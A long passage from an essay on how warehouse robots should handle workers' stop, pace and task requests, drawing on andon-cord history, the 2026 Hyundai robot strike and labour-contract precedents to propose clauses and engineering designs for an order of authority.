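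Accounts conflict about a third plant, NUMMI in Fremont, California, which was a joint venture between Toyota and General Motors. *How to Change a Culture*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, reports that when GM staff asked whether Toyota really meant to give these workers the right to stop the line, Toyota replied that it meant to give them "the obligation to stop it". In return, management promised that a team leader would come to help within the job cycle, about a minute. The article, whose author had helped Toyota train the plant's staff, describes workers who embraced the system.

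Parker and Slaughter (1989), in *Management's "Ideal" Concept*, argue that the cord served to make people work faster. On their account, managers sped up the line until warning lights came on, fixed the stations where they did, and then sped up the line again or removed workers. A board that stayed green meant the line still had slack to remove. A Mazda worker told them about a colleague who had pulled the cord several times in one day. The next day, managers came to watch her and set up a video camera. Trying to keep up, she worked past the end of her station, fell off a two-foot platform and injured her ankle. The managers told her it was her own fault for not pulling the cord.

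Parker and Slaughter were campaigning against the system, and the Mazda story is one worker's account of what happened to another, but the risk they describe doesn't depend on bad faith. If a fleet manager logs pace requests, the log also shows which stations never make any, and it would be natural to raise the target at those stations. An employer that wants honest requests has to rule out using the log against either the workers who make them or those who don't.

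### Stop requests

A robot should obey every stop request because a needless stop does little harm, while failing to stop when it should can break someone's ankle. If the tote robot halts needlessly for a minute, station 6 loses at most five units. Ten such stops in a shift would lose at most 50 units, or about 2% of the station's output. The robot should obey a stop request even from a visiting lorry driver, who has no authority to tell it where to go but may be the only person who can see a leg behind it.

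US rules for offshore oil and gas sites already work this way among people. Under the federal regulations published in the eCFR, everyone on a site may stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal, and anyone told to stop must do so immediately. The person in charge must ensure that the work stops in an orderly and safe way. By analogy, a robot told to stop while holding a raised load should hold it steady or lower it, not let go.

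A stop request should halt the robots near the person who asks and leave the rest of the site running, because people tend not to use a control whose effects are much larger than their problem. The MIT Sloan Management Review article describes a worker near Detroit who fitted the wrong part to a car in 1995 and noticed the mistake too late to reach the car. His only control was a red button about 30 paces away that would have shut down the entire line, and he did nothing.

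Workers also hesitate to use a stop control if it draws attention to them. According to Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026), a worker who pulls the cord lights a lamp, brings a supervisor, and has her name attached to whatever follows. If she keeps quiet, nothing happens to her that day, and someone else encounters the defect later. The proposed record of a stop therefore leaves out the worker's name.

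South Korean builders provide some evidence on what encourages people to stop work. Samsung C&T's *Stop Work Authority for Worker Participation and Communication* reports 654,957 uses of the right to stop work between March 2021 and December 2025. The company guarantees anonymity, makes up lost pay and rewards people who take part. Bizhankook's *The 'Right to Stop Work' to Prevent Industrial Accidents* found that GS E&C, another of the country's six largest listed builders, reported 95 uses in a year in which Samsung C&T reported 236,334. Samsung C&T's total doesn't measure how many disasters were avoided, because it probably includes many minor hazards that workers reported through its app, and the rewards will have pushed it up. Bizhankook also cites a union survey of 1,660 workers at the ten largest builders. About 72% had never asked to stop work, and 11% had asked and been ignored. Only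 17.3% felt that they really had the right.

The main objection is that someone could misuse stops to annoy a colleague or get a rest. A record without names does make that person harder to find, but it still shows where and when stops happen, so a supervisor can go there and check the pace before suspecting anyone.

### A manager's order to resume

If the picker stops the robot because its stack is leaning and the supervisor, who has a lorry to fill, orders it to carry on, the robot should stay stopped. Offshore, work may resume only when one designated person determines that the danger has passed or never existed, and that decision must be recorded in writing as soon as practicable. Everyone must know at all times who holds this authority, including when it passes to someone else. Toyota similarly says that work won't resume until somebody has resolved the problem.

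The offshore rule covers only imminent danger of death, serious injury or serious environmental harm. The proposal extends it to every stop, because a robot can't reliably tell whether a worker stopped it for a serious or trivial reason. Most stops needn't involve the safety lead. For example, if the picker halted the robot because it was about to nudge her bench, she can move the bench and release the robot herself.

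Her colleagues might object that the safety lead works for the employer and will feel the same pressure about the lorry. The site could instead require the consent of whoever stopped the robot, but she may have gone home or be mistaken, and one person could then keep a machine stopped indefinitely. It seems better to choose a safety lead whose pay doesn't depend on output, and to have that person write down what they saw. Releasing the robot doesn't oblige the picker to work beside it. She keeps her legal right to refuse, and an expert quoted in the magazine Safety+Health suggests moving a worker who still feels uneasy to other tasks, even if the employer has found the job safe.

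### Safety objections

When a picker says, "That stack will tip if you take the corner so fast," the robot should hold the delivery and call the safety lead. The warning doesn't call for an emergency stop, but it is too urgent to leave for a weekly meeting. The robot can also offer to take the corner at walking pace or use another aisle. If the picker is satisfied with that, the delivery can go on while the safety lead decides about the next stack.

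Research on repair crews suggests that workers stop more readily when there is another way to get the job done. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes three months of fieldwork at a water utility, during which one of the researchers rode along with six crews. The crews often stopped work and treated this as routine. Operators who worked alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs to another crew. They didn't have to justify the decision, and a crew with better equipment or more people could finish the work. Safety checklists led to a stop only once. When the next crew would have faced the same conditions, workers saw no point in stopping and carried on.

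The study covers only ten operators at one company and doesn't involve robots, but its lesson for station 6 is still plausible. A picker may well keep quiet about a leaning stack if reporting it would make a lorry late, but she has less reason to if she can get the same goods by a safer route.

The two-minute limit for a reply copies NUMMI's promise of help within the job cycle, since station 6 gets a tote every two minutes. The limit for a decision is a compromise between time to respond and lost output. Samsung C&T aims to respond within two hours, and 89.1% of 3,832 people in its 2024 survey had seen a hazard fixed in that time. But if the objection held up every delivery to station 6, the station would lose 600 units in two hours, a quarter of the shift's output, compared with 75 in fifteen minutes.

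Meeting those limits requires someone who is free to come, and a night shift with one supervisor may not have anyone. The Lean Enterprise Institute treats team leaders' ability to respond as the key issue with andon. A site that can't provide a responder should run fewer robots or slower ones, because people learn not to object when a hold runs long and nobody is on the way. Lean Blog describes a hospital that invited staff to "stop the line" over patient safety, then routed their calls to an email inbox or to a phone that sometimes went to voicemail.

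### Pace requests

Suppose the picker at Station 6 asks at three o'clock to slow from 300 units an hour to 240, and the lorry leaves at six. Under the rule, she gets the first 15% off her rate at once, which lowers it to 255 and lengthens the gap between totes from 120 seconds to about 141. Over three hours the station falls 135 units short, or 5.6% of its 2,400-unit shift. If the five other stations make up two thirds of that by each picking 306 units an hour instead of 300, the net loss is 45 units.

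Her request to slow down by another 15 units an hour goes to the supervisor. While she waits ten minutes for an answer at 255, she makes two or three more picks than she would at 240. If no answer comes by then, the station slows to 240 until someone answers, so a supervisor can't refuse her by staying silent. The floor of 225 prevents an unanswered request from nearly halting the station.

The case for granting the first part of the picker's request without asking anyone is that the employer knows the most it can lose, while nobody knows what another three hours at 300 an hour will do to her shoulder. The fleet manager has to make the change, and her quota for the shift must fall from 2,400 to 2,265 to match.

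The effect on other stations grows when pickers at several stations ask to slow down at once. If two stations slow down by 15%, the other four have to pick 315 an hour to make up two thirds of the shortfall. If three slow down, the remaining three have to pick 330, a 10% increase that their pickers never agreed to. If all six slow down, no station can make up the shortfall, and the site loses 810 units in three hours. A sensible limit is that no station's rate may rise by more than 2% to cover for others. The first request at station 6 just meets that limit. A second request goes to the supervisor, who can send help, leave some orders for a later lorry or refuse. Six requests within ten minutes probably mean that the pickers are acting together, and the supervisor should talk to them.

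One slow afternoon reduces the site's output by 45 units, and one in every shift of a five-day week reduces it by 225. More importantly, a station that needs relief every day probably has the wrong target. If one station makes three requests in ten shifts, say, the site should review its target of 300 instead of granting the same exception again.

Depending on where the bottleneck is, the same request can make far more units miss the lorry, or none. Suppose every order on the lorry needs one item from each of the six stations, and only station 6 stocks its item. Its 135 missing units leave 135 orders incomplete, so 810 units miss the lorry, most of them already picked. The supervisor then has good reason to overrule the automatic grant and send a second picker to station 6. If instead any station can fill any order and the packers can handle only 1,700 units an hour, the slowdown doesn't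 reduce output. Six stations at 300 units an hour send the packers 1,800. With station 6 at 255, they still get 1,755, so nobody else needs to speed up.

An employer may reply that everyone will take the 15% every day, and that 255 will become the real target. This could happen, and the employer couldn't tell from the number of requests alone whether 300 was too fast or 255 was simply more pleasant. Data on errors, missed breaks and light duty would help settle it. Workers, on the other hand, worry that a polite request to a robot will replace bargaining over the target. According to Parker and Slaughter, older American car contracts let unions file grievances, and even strike, over work standards, while at NUMMI the cord replaced much of that protection. The 15% band is meant to help workers get through an afternoon and shouldn't be used to set the target.

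### Task requests

If the picker asks for a roll of tape from the stores, the robot should fetch it only if the trip is short and no delivery will be late. The employer otherwise decides which jobs come first, and the exception for short detours serves the employer too. If the robot refuses a forty-second detour and the picker spends two minutes walking to the stores, the station loses ten units.

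Small favours add up, however. If forty workers each use a robot for one minute an hour, they take up two thirds of its time. Confident people will also ask more often than new starters or agency staff. A site can cap the total time spent on favours each hour. Once the cap is reached, the robot can fetch the tape on its next trip past the stores.

An emergency reverses the usual priority. If someone collapses and a colleague asks for the first-aid kit, the tote waits, whoever the colleague is.

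### Two workers who disagree

Suppose the picker tells the robot to stop, and a colleague tells it to keep going because it is blocking her way. The robot should stop, because the picker may have seen something that the colleague hasn't. One person's request should be enough to halt a machine. Safety+Health describes the bystander effect, in which workers notice something unsafe but say nothing.

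Each worker may request a change of pace only at her own station. A packer who has run out of parcels can't make the picker at station 6 work faster, but can ask the supervisor for parcels from elsewhere. If two pickers want the same robot in different places, the robot continues its current job until the supervisor decides. This favours whoever the fleet manager had already sent the robot to help, which may not be fair, but it stops people from competing to give the robot the latest order.

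Giving priority to caution gives a veto to the most nervous or most hostile person on the shift. That veto should last only until the safety lead arrives, and no more than five minutes.

Little robotics research addresses such disputes. Paster, Rogers and colleagues (2023), in *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023 Intelligent Disobedience in an Elderly Care Home*, set out five steps for a robot that may need to disobey. The robot establishes its lasting objectives, such as safety, identifies what the person wants now, works out how they expect to get it, checks for a conflict, and mediates by refusing, explaining or offering an alternative. The researchers acknowledge that these steps give no explicit guidance for several users with conflicting aims.

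Their main example also shows the danger of guessing at motives. A care-home resident asks for his bag, and the robot infers that he wants the cigarettes in it and offers chewing gum instead. They point out that he might have wanted his phone. A tote robot should likewise answer a picker's request for fewer totes without speculating about whether the picker is tired or lazy.

### How a robot should decline an order

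Several of these rules require the robot to refuse requests, sometimes from a manager. In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) propose that the robot check, in order, whether it can carry out the command, whether doing so is safe, whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and whether it fits the robot's other work. Any refusal must come with reasons that the person can dispute. Their position paper includes worked examples but no experiment.

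They also propose which refusals a person may override. A person can't override a refusal to do something impossible, and shouldn't override one that protects bystanders, who haven't consented to the risk. So the tote robot should refuse a supervisor's order to drive at full speed past a cleaner, however senior the supervisor is. Users may overrule the robot if the only danger is to themselves, or if its objection is legal or ethical. In an emergency, they may also overrule it to prevent delay or accept damage to the machine. To override a safety or efficiency refusal, a person must show that they have the authority and accept liability for the result.

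Some of this fits a work floor badly. Slavkovik and colleagues have in mind someone like a surgeon, who understands a risk and accepts it, whereas a picker may accept a risk to herself because she is behind on her quota. In that case, the safety lead should decide. A picker also shouldn't have to accept liability to get a first-aid kit, though an employer can reasonably demand that of a supervisor who acts on the firm's behalf. The robot has to obey a stop request without running any checks, because it would still be moving while it ran them.

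In another of their examples, a cleaning robot declines to mop up a spill because another robot is scheduled to clean that floor later. In a warehouse, that refusal would be dangerous unless the robot also warned people and alerted the robot responsible. In a good refusal, the robot tells the worker what happens next. For the picker's request, the robot might say, "I can bring totes for 255 an hour now. I've asked Priya about 240, and she has until ten past three to answer." That takes a few seconds and tells the picker who will answer and by when, which gives her a reason to keep making requests.

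Questioning every command would slow the robot down, so Slavkovik and colleagues describe three ways to decide when it should consider refusing. It can follow a fixed list, react when something crosses a threshold, such as when its battery runs low, or learn from experience which contexts, tasks and users call for scrutiny. Learning is a bad fit for a shared floor because the robot might learn to scrutinise one picker's requests more than her colleagues', and she couldn't contest a rule that nobody had written down. Fixed lists and thresholds are cruder, but people can read them in advance.

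### Speech that the robot overhears

A robot that listens for requests also picks up conversations. Wright, Collins and Cameron (2022), in *When Robots Interact with Groups, Where Does the Trust Reside?*, imagine a barista robot that overhears its co-workers discussing a chance to unionise. It could tell the boss, warn the co-workers that it will do so, or do nothing. The paper leaves open whether the robot's first duty is to company policy or to its team.

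A warehouse robot should do nothing and keep no record. The conversation isn't a request, so the robot has no reason to act on it. US federal labour law also generally forbids employers from spying on union activity, and an employer could hardly defend a report on the grounds that a robot made it. Warning the co-workers would be little better, since they would learn that their employer was listening.

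The software could use the same microphone to detect a threat of violence or a plan to steal stock, as employers may point out, but only by analysing every other conversation too. Workers who suspected this would go quiet around the robot, and the employer would no longer hear their safety objections. The proposal's only exception is a call to stop. If somebody shouts "stop!" at a forklift driver and the tote robot halts as well, the site loses a few seconds, and the software still doesn't need to store who shouted.

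## Agreeing the rule with the workforce

The proposed rules for station 6 depend on numbers, such as the 15% by which a picker can slow her totes without permission. Whoever chooses these numbers can usually change them too, so even fair rules give pickers little protection if management alone controls the settings. Management could cut the 15% to 5% in the last week of November, when the site is busy. A picker who asks for a slower pace would then get 285 units an hour instead of 255, and would probably learn of the change from the robot.

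Who writes the rule also affects whether people use it, as the rarely pulled cords at Ford's Dearborn plant suggest. It affects how well the numbers are chosen too. The 15% band adds about 21 seconds between totes, and workers with sore shoulders are best placed to say whether that relieves them.

### Four ways to write the rule

| Arrangement | Who decides if the sides disagree | Main advantage | Main weakness |
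|---|---|---|---|
| Management alone | Management | It can correct a mistake the same day | It can withdraw a protection just as fast |
| Consultation | Management, after hearing the workforce | Problems come out before the robots start | Management can listen and change nothing |
| Joint committee | Both sides, or an outsider if they deadlock | It can adjust numbers between contract talks | It stalls if nobody has named the outsider |
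| Collective agreement with a veto | Neither side can make a change alone | Protections survive the busy season | It can block useful changes as well |

Management has good reasons to want control over fixing faults and changing routes. The software changes often, the employer is responsible for accidents, and when the fleet management software sends robots down a blocked aisle, the correction can't wait for next month's meeting. Giving workers a veto over every setting would delay corrections that the pickers want too. But these reasons don't explain why management should be free to change whose stop request a robot obeys, since that rule has no reason to vary from month to month.

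A site can therefore use several of these arrangements at once. Management could set routes and priorities alone, a joint committee could adjust the pace band, and the right to stop a robot could change only with the union's consent. Management should always be free to add a protection, but would need agreement to remove one.

German works councils already have co-determination rights over much of this, but some sites elsewhere have fewer options. In the United States, a warehouse without a union can't just set up a staff committee and negotiate with it, because federal labour law forbids employers to dominate or support a labour organisation. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board ruled that Electromation, a manufacturer, had broken this law by creating employee committees on matters such as absenteeism and pay. Asking pickers for suggestions is legally safer, but it leaves the decision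 with management.

### Hyundai's union and the Atlas robots

The biggest recent dispute over who decides about robots took place at Hyundai Motor in South Korea. Hyundai owns Boston Dynamics, which makes the Atlas humanoid. In January 2026, Hyundai announced plans to build 30,000 of them a year by 2028, according to Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026). The first would work at its plant near Savannah, Georgia, and later ones at its sites worldwide. Just Auto reports that the robots were to start with sequencing, or putting parts in the order the line needs them. Hyundai said they would take on higher-risk work and reduce the physical strain on people.

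The union answered on 22 January in an internal letter seen by Reuters. It warned of "employment shocks" and demanded a veto over deployment, telling members that "not a single robot" using new technology would enter the workplace without a labour–management agreement (ARY News, *Hyundai Motor's Korean union warns of humanoid robot plan*, 2026).

Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union set to leverage strike against Atlas robot deployment*, reports that when pay talks opened on 6 May, the union wanted 30% of the previous year's net profit as a bonus, over 3 trillion won in total, along with "guaranteed employment and working conditions related to AI". Management found the second demand unusually difficult because, although the two sides had bargained over wages for decades, a job guarantee would limit how the company could reorganise its factories years later. Money was also tighter, as operating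 profit had fallen 30.8% in the first quarter after new US tariffs, and Chinese carmakers were gaining ground.

In the union's strike vote on 24 June, 37,348 of its 39,668 members voted and 34,371 supported a strike, which is 92% of the votes cast and 86.65% of the membership (양, 2026, *현대차 노조 파업 가결⋯찬성 86.65%*). *Hyundai robot strike* (Stan, 2026) wrongly applied the 92% to all 39,668 members, and *Hyundai Motor, labor union tentatively reach wage deal* (The Korea Times, 2026) described a "400,000-member union", about ten times its real size.

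By 6 July, Hyundai Motor and its union were close to a special agreement to consult the union on matters from AI adoption to the running of electric-vehicle plants, according to 이데일리's *현대차 노사 '미래 협약'…AI·배터리·공장 운영까지 노조와 협의한다* (2026). The union still held 15 strikes between 13 July and 21 August, totalling 60 hours, according to the Korean news site 아이뉴스24. The last strike, which lasted eight hours, was the union's first full-day strike since 2016. Because the plants run two shifts, the lines stood idle for about 120 hours.

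### What the strike was about

BHRRC's *Hyundai Motor workers stage first-ever strike over introduction of humanoid robot* (2026) presents the July stoppage at Hyundai as the first in the world's car industry over humanoids. Hyundai rejected that description, saying in a statement quoted in Ars Technica's *Hyundai claims humanoid robot plan is not part of talks* (2026) that the union's demands focused on compensation (wages, bonuses and a later retirement age).

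The dispute is best described as one about pay in which jobs and the deployment of robots were also at stake. 아이뉴스24's list of the main disputed points includes wages, bonuses, retirement and the reinstatement of dismissed workers, but not robots. Yet the union had included AI and jobs in its formal demands, and the company's announcement of the settlement included terms on robotics. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor wage deal clears hurdle for new vehicle production*, also names new technology as one of the key issues that held up a deal.

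The union wanted a say over whether the robots would come and what would happen to its members' jobs. Nothing in these accounts suggests that its demand covered commands on the floor. No Atlas was at work in Ulsan for anyone to stop or slow down, and the first were due in Georgia two years later. Even a complete veto over the robots' arrival would not have provided a rule for what a robot should do when a worker tells it to wait.

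### What the strike cost and what the deal contained

Lee's report on the deal puts Hyundai's lost sales at more than 1 trillion won. The Korea Times, citing industry sources, gives a figure of more than 2.3 trillion won (about $1.7 billion). The higher estimate comes with a count of 55,200 unbuilt vehicles, or roughly 42 million won each, which is a plausible average price. For the same number of vehicles, 1 trillion won would be only 18 million each, which is low for a line-up that includes the Grandeur saloon and the Tucson. The lower estimate may cover fewer strike days. Both estimates measure sales rather than profit, and a factory can recover some lost output through overtime.

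Hyundai and its union reached a tentative deal on 25 August, 111 days after their first meeting. It raised monthly base pay by 100,000 won, paid a bonus of 400% plus 12.7 million won, and gave each worker 15 shares. It postponed the dispute over regular bonuses to 2027 and promised to raise the retirement age if the law changes. Hyundai also dropped ten damages and asset-seizure cases over union activity (최, 2026, *현대차, 임협 111일만에 잠정합의⋯성과금 400%+1270만원*).

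Members voted on 31 August. Choi (2026), in *Hyundai Motor union approves tentative wage agreement, with 61.55% in favor*, reports that 19,183 members voted in favour, or 61.55% of the 31,166 who voted. Another 8,472 abstained, so supporters made up 48% of the whole membership, well below the 86.65% who had backed a strike in June.

| On robots | What the union sought | What the August deal gave |
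|---|---|---|
| Deployment | No robot without its agreement | Transparent information about new projects and how they are progressing |
| Disagreements | A veto | A promise to "jointly respond" to changes in the industry |
| Jobs | No job losses and no worse conditions because of AI | 500 new technical workers: 200 in late 2027 and 300 in 2028 |

The union also accepted that robotics and physical AI (AI that controls machines) were essential to the company's survival. 함 (2026), in *현대차 임협 111일만 극적 봉합…'파업 손실' 털고 미래차 전환 속도*, considers it significant that a joint response to changes in manufacturing is now in writing. Hearing about a project before the machines arrive may well help the union. But none of the published terms covers what happens if the union objects to a plan the company has shared, so Hyundai appears free to go ahead.

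권 and 황 (2026), in *로봇 공장 만든다면서 생산직 500명 채용···현대차 노사 묘한 타협*, interpret Hyundai's 500 hires as a trade in which the union made concessions on the speed of automation in return for job security. The hires equal about 1.3% of the union's membership and come while Hyundai rebuilds a plant and a production line, which will force many people to change jobs. The workforce could still shrink, because more than 500 people may retire.

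The strikes probably didn't win the terms on robots. The sides had nearly agreed on consultation a week before the first walkout. Kia, Hyundai's sister company, reached a tentative deal on the same day as Hyundai without striking, and its terms also included a joint response to industrial change, 아이뉴스24 reports. Kia's union may have benefited from the pressure at Hyundai, which weakens the comparison. Still, it suggests that employers will agree fairly readily to share information but will resist a veto even when they lose weeks of production.

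In *Hyundai's AI-era wage reform faces productivity test*, Lee (2026) reports that Hyundai and the union had been reviewing fixed monthly pay for production workers as part of the talks. Experts warned that such a system should protect incomes without reducing productivity. At station 6, fixed pay would let a picker ask for fewer totes without losing money. Management would reasonably want another way to deal with a picker who asks for fewer every day.

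### Lordstown and the speed of the line

The pace of work caused the March 1972 strike at General Motors' plant in Lordstown, Ohio. The plant built the Chevrolet Vega and used robots for much of the welding. It could turn out about 100 cars an hour, which gave a worker 36 seconds for each car, when a more usual rate was around 60 an hour, or one a minute. In late 1971 a new GM division took over the plant, cut several hundred jobs and spread their tasks among the remaining workers. Workers filed thousands of grievances and let cars go by unfinished, and GM accused some of them of sabotage. The local branch of the United Auto Workers then voted by 97% to strike and stayed out for about three weeks.

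GM argued that merging two operations had left duplicate jobs, and that the Vega had to be cheap to build to compete with imports from Volkswagen and Toyota. This was a serious argument, since small foreign cars were taking customers from Detroit's carmakers. But it justifies an efficient plant better than it justifies any particular workload, and GM had increased the workload without the workers' agreement.

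The settlement at Lordstown restored many of the jobs and withdrew many of the penalties, but the line stayed fast. The workload there had risen when the number of workers fell, with no change in the conveyor's speed, so a pace clause has to limit units per person. If a warehouse agreement only fixed the interval between totes at two minutes, the employer could ask for twelve picks from each tote instead of ten, which would raise the picker's rate from 300 to 360 units an hour.

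The strikers could stop work mid-contract because GM's national agreement with the UAW allowed strikes over production standards. The agreement also required standards to take account of what a normal worker could reasonably do, and let a worker who disputed a job's workload have it re-examined. Hyundai's plants have gone further in practice by bargaining over line speeds and staffing. In 2019 the company increased output of its Palisade, a large SUV, only after union representatives agreed. Customers were already waiting months for the car, and such delays are management's best argument against these arrangements.

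### The dockworkers' limits on automation

American dockworkers won something close to the veto that Hyundai's union sought. In October 2024 members of the International Longshoremen's Association closed ports from Maine to Texas for three days. They returned to work after the employers' group, the United States Maritime Alliance, offered a pay rise of about 62% over six years, but the two sides did not settle the issue of automation until January 2025. Nearly 99% of voting members approved the contract in February, and it runs until September 2030.

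The port contract keeps a ban on fully automated terminals and equipment. It still requires the two sides to agree on staffing and worker protections before an employer brings in semi-automated machines, and it reportedly ties new semi-automated cranes to additional union jobs. The employers argued that ports with no land to expand into need denser container stacks and newer cranes to handle more cargo, and the contract gives them a way to modernise.

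However, the definitions have caused trouble. The previous contract defined full automation as machinery "devoid of human interaction". A crane can move a container most of the way by itself and still fall outside that definition if a remote operator guides the last few feet. An order of authority could fail in the same way. If it requires "human approval" before a robot resumes after a stop, a control-room operator who clicks "yes" without looking would satisfy it. The clause should specify who decides and what that person must inspect.

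The dockworkers also had unusual bargaining power because they could close most of the container trade on two coasts within hours. Pickers at a single warehouse are unlikely to get the same terms, because a retailer can often send orders to another warehouse during a strike.

### The auto workers' position in 2026

Shawn Fain, president of the United Auto Workers, spoke about AI and robotics at the union's convention in Detroit in June 2026. According to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs*, he was less concerned about the technology itself than about who benefits from it. The union wants workers to share in productivity gains and wants guarantees that automation won't simply mean fewer jobs.

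Carmakers reply that they face intense competition, much of it from China, and that productive factories attract the investment that keeps them open. General Motors says that about 50 collaborative robots at its Factory ZERO in Detroit improve safety, flexibility and efficiency, and that they need people to work with them. The company had also recently laid off more than 1,000 workers connected with electric-vehicle production. Carscoops doesn't show that the robots caused those layoffs, but GM's employees might understandably connect them.

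This is a bargaining position so far, and the union's main Detroit contracts don't expire until April 2028. It also doesn't settle the pace of work. If robots double a station's output, the employer could share the gain by raising wages, shortening the shift or letting people work more slowly. Raising wages with the pace at 300 units an hour would meet a demand for a share of the gains but wouldn't help the picker's shoulder.

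### Clauses for an agreement on robot commands

No published labour contract appears to specify whose spoken instructions a robot must follow, but a site can put together most of one from clauses that unions and employers have used for other purposes.

| Clause | What it would provide at station 6 | Closest precedent in a real agreement | What is new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pace band | Up to 15% slower for three hours at the picker's request, measured in units per person | Workload standards in GM's contracts; limits on rooms per shift in some US hotel contracts | The worker changes the pace herself, during the shift |
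| No penalty for stops | No discipline, lost quota units or lower rating for stopping a robot | The right to be relieved from an unsafe job in US steel contracts | It covers every stop, without asking whether the danger was real |
| Access to logs | Union representatives see stops, pace requests and refusals by station | Norway's 1975 agreement on computer systems at work; limits on the use of GPS data at UPS | The logs show which orders a robot refused |
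| Review dates | After one month, after the first peak season, then every six months | Fixed contract terms and joint technology committees | High numbers of requests trigger an early review of the target |
| Notice of software changes | Fourteen days' notice of any update that alters whose orders the robot follows | Notice of new technology in many contracts; information sharing at Hyundai | It covers updates to machines already on the floor |

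The pace band has the weakest precedent. Hotel unions negotiate the number of rooms a housekeeper must clean, but they do so months ahead and for everyone. Employers will object that they can't schedule a lorry if each picker can alter the rate. The time limit and the supervisor's power to overrule partly meet this objection. The clause should also include the 2% cap on how much other stations may have to speed up. Without it, the union would have negotiated relief for one member with no limit on how much faster five others might have to work.

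A ban on penalizing workers for stopping a robot is easier to defend, because steel companies and other employers have long accepted a similar rule for dangerous work. Steelworkers had to believe a condition was unsafe, however, while a robot should stop for anybody and for any reason. An employer may want an exception for sabotage, which is fair if the proof comes from something other than the stop log, such as a witness.

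An agreement that gives access to logs also needs to limit their use. The Teamsters' contract with the delivery company UPS, for example, generally bars the company from dismissing a driver solely on the basis of GPS data, except in cases of dishonesty. An agreement for station 6 could bar the use of robot logs against individuals in the same way, and also forbid management to raise a station's target because its pickers make few requests. Representatives also need someone who can tell whether the logs are complete. Norway's 1975 agreement between the national union and employers' confederations provided for workers' representatives who specialised in computer systems.

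Review dates matter because most of the proposed numbers are guesses. Contracts often last three years or more, and a pace band that turns out to be useless or ruinous shouldn't last that long. The contract can set out the principles, such as the right to stop a robot, and leave the percentages and time limits to an annex that a joint committee can amend. If the committee can't agree, the existing numbers should stay in force until an arbitrator decides. This favours whichever side prefers the current numbers, so the arbitrator needs a deadline, perhaps 30 days.

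Older technology agreements are least likely to cover notice of software changes well. Their drafters were thinking of the delivery of new machines, but a vendor can change overnight whose commands a robot accepts, without anyone on the floor noticing. Fourteen days' notice is too long for an urgent safety or security fix, so the employer should be able to install one immediately and tell the union within a day, provided that the fix doesn't remove a protection. An employer's promises to a union don't bind the vendor, so the purchase contract has to require the vendor to describe each update in advance and let the site refuse or postpone it.

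## Building the order of authority into the robot

Once a site has agreed on its rule, engineers have to decide which machine or person carries out each part of it. A language model can misunderstand a sentence, fleet management software can lose its network connection, and a supervisor can be at lunch when a request comes in. A stop has to work in all three situations, while a request for 240 units an hour can wait a few minutes.

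| Part of the rule | Where it belongs | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Stops, and speed limits close to people | Safety-rated hardware on the robot and at the station | It works when the software has crashed or the network is down |
| Pace bands and task priorities | Fleet manager | It controls every robot, so it can keep a second one from making up the difference |
| Working out what a worker has asked for | Language model | People phrase requests in too many ways for a fixed list |
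| Disputed cases | A named human | Somebody has to look at the stack, or weigh a sore shoulder against a lorry |

Suppose the picker says, "Can you ease off a bit? My shoulder's killing me." The language model records this as a pace request from station 6 with no rate given. Ordinary code in the fleet manager then looks up the agreed band, cuts the rate from 300 to 255 units an hour and returns a confirmation for the robot to speak aloud. The model doesn't determine whether she is entitled to the lower rate, so most of its mistakes do limited harm. If it mistakes a remark to a colleague for a pace request, the station loses at most 135 units over three hours, and she can cancel the change when she hears the confirmation. Recording a warning about a leaning stack as a pace request would be worse, so the proposed rules treat doubtful cases as safety objections.

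The software also has to recognise when nobody has asked for anything. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six vision-language-action models in simulation, giving each an empty instruction, as might happen when speech recognition drops a sentence. All six moved in every episode, and five often completed a task that nobody had requested. Their training data paired every input with a demonstrated action, so they had no examples of waiting. A check outside the model did better by comparing the planned movement with the one the model would make for an empty instruction, and holding the robot still if the two nearly matched. For five of the six models, this worked on inputs that contained no task.

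### Emergency stops, protective stops and a spoken "stop"

Universal Robots, a maker of collaborative arms, describes two kinds of hardware stop. A person triggers an emergency stop by pressing a red button, and the robot comes to a controlled halt, then loses drive power. The company says this kind of stop "should not be part of a daily routine". A protective stop, which the company calls a safeguard stop, typically begins when a light curtain or scanner detects someone. The robot stands still with its power on while the safety circuit monitors it, and it may resume automatically once the way is clear.

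Engineers also sort stops by what happens to the power. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, a category 0 stop cuts power immediately, so the arm may leave its programmed path as each joint brakes. Category 1 brings the robot to a controlled stop and then cuts the power, while category 2 leaves it on. The difference matters if the robot is holding something, because some machines need power to keep a load raised or a gripper closed.

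Under the proposed rules, anyone may request a stop several times a shift, and the robot stays stopped until a person releases it. A site could support this by wiring a stop button at each station into the robot's protective-stop circuit and setting that input to require a manual reset. An emergency stop is too drastic for this, and a protective stop without the manual reset may end without anyone's consent. The OPC Foundation, which publishes standards for industrial communication, notes that the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required robots to have a protective stop for connecting external devices, so arms built to that standard have somewhere to attach the button. A mobile robot needs a safety-rated radio link to the button and has to stop if it loses the link. If it halted only because the picker crossed its path, it can still move on when she has passed, since she didn't ask it to stop.

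Under the European Union's Machinery Regulation, if a machine has several control positions, using one must lock out the others, except for their stop controls. Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. Releasing an emergency stop may permit a restart but must not cause one. Neither operators nor the machine itself may change its safety settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning. This rules out a machine that raises its own speed limit near people after a month without accidents. The machine must also keep a log of safety-software versions for five years, but only to show regulators that it complies, so workers' representatives would need their own right of access to check an overnight update.

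Manufacturers can estimate how often a hardware stop will fail. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Stop Function* gives the probability of a dangerous failure as 2.87 × 10⁻⁸ per hour for the emergency stop and 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ for the protective stop. For thirty such robots running day and night, this would mean one dangerous failure of the emergency stop in about 130 years and one of the protective stop in about 21 years. Nobody can give a comparable figure for a learned model, because its errors depend on background noise, the speaker's accent and wording, and the version the vendor last installed. The signal for either hardware stop should therefore not pass through a learned model.

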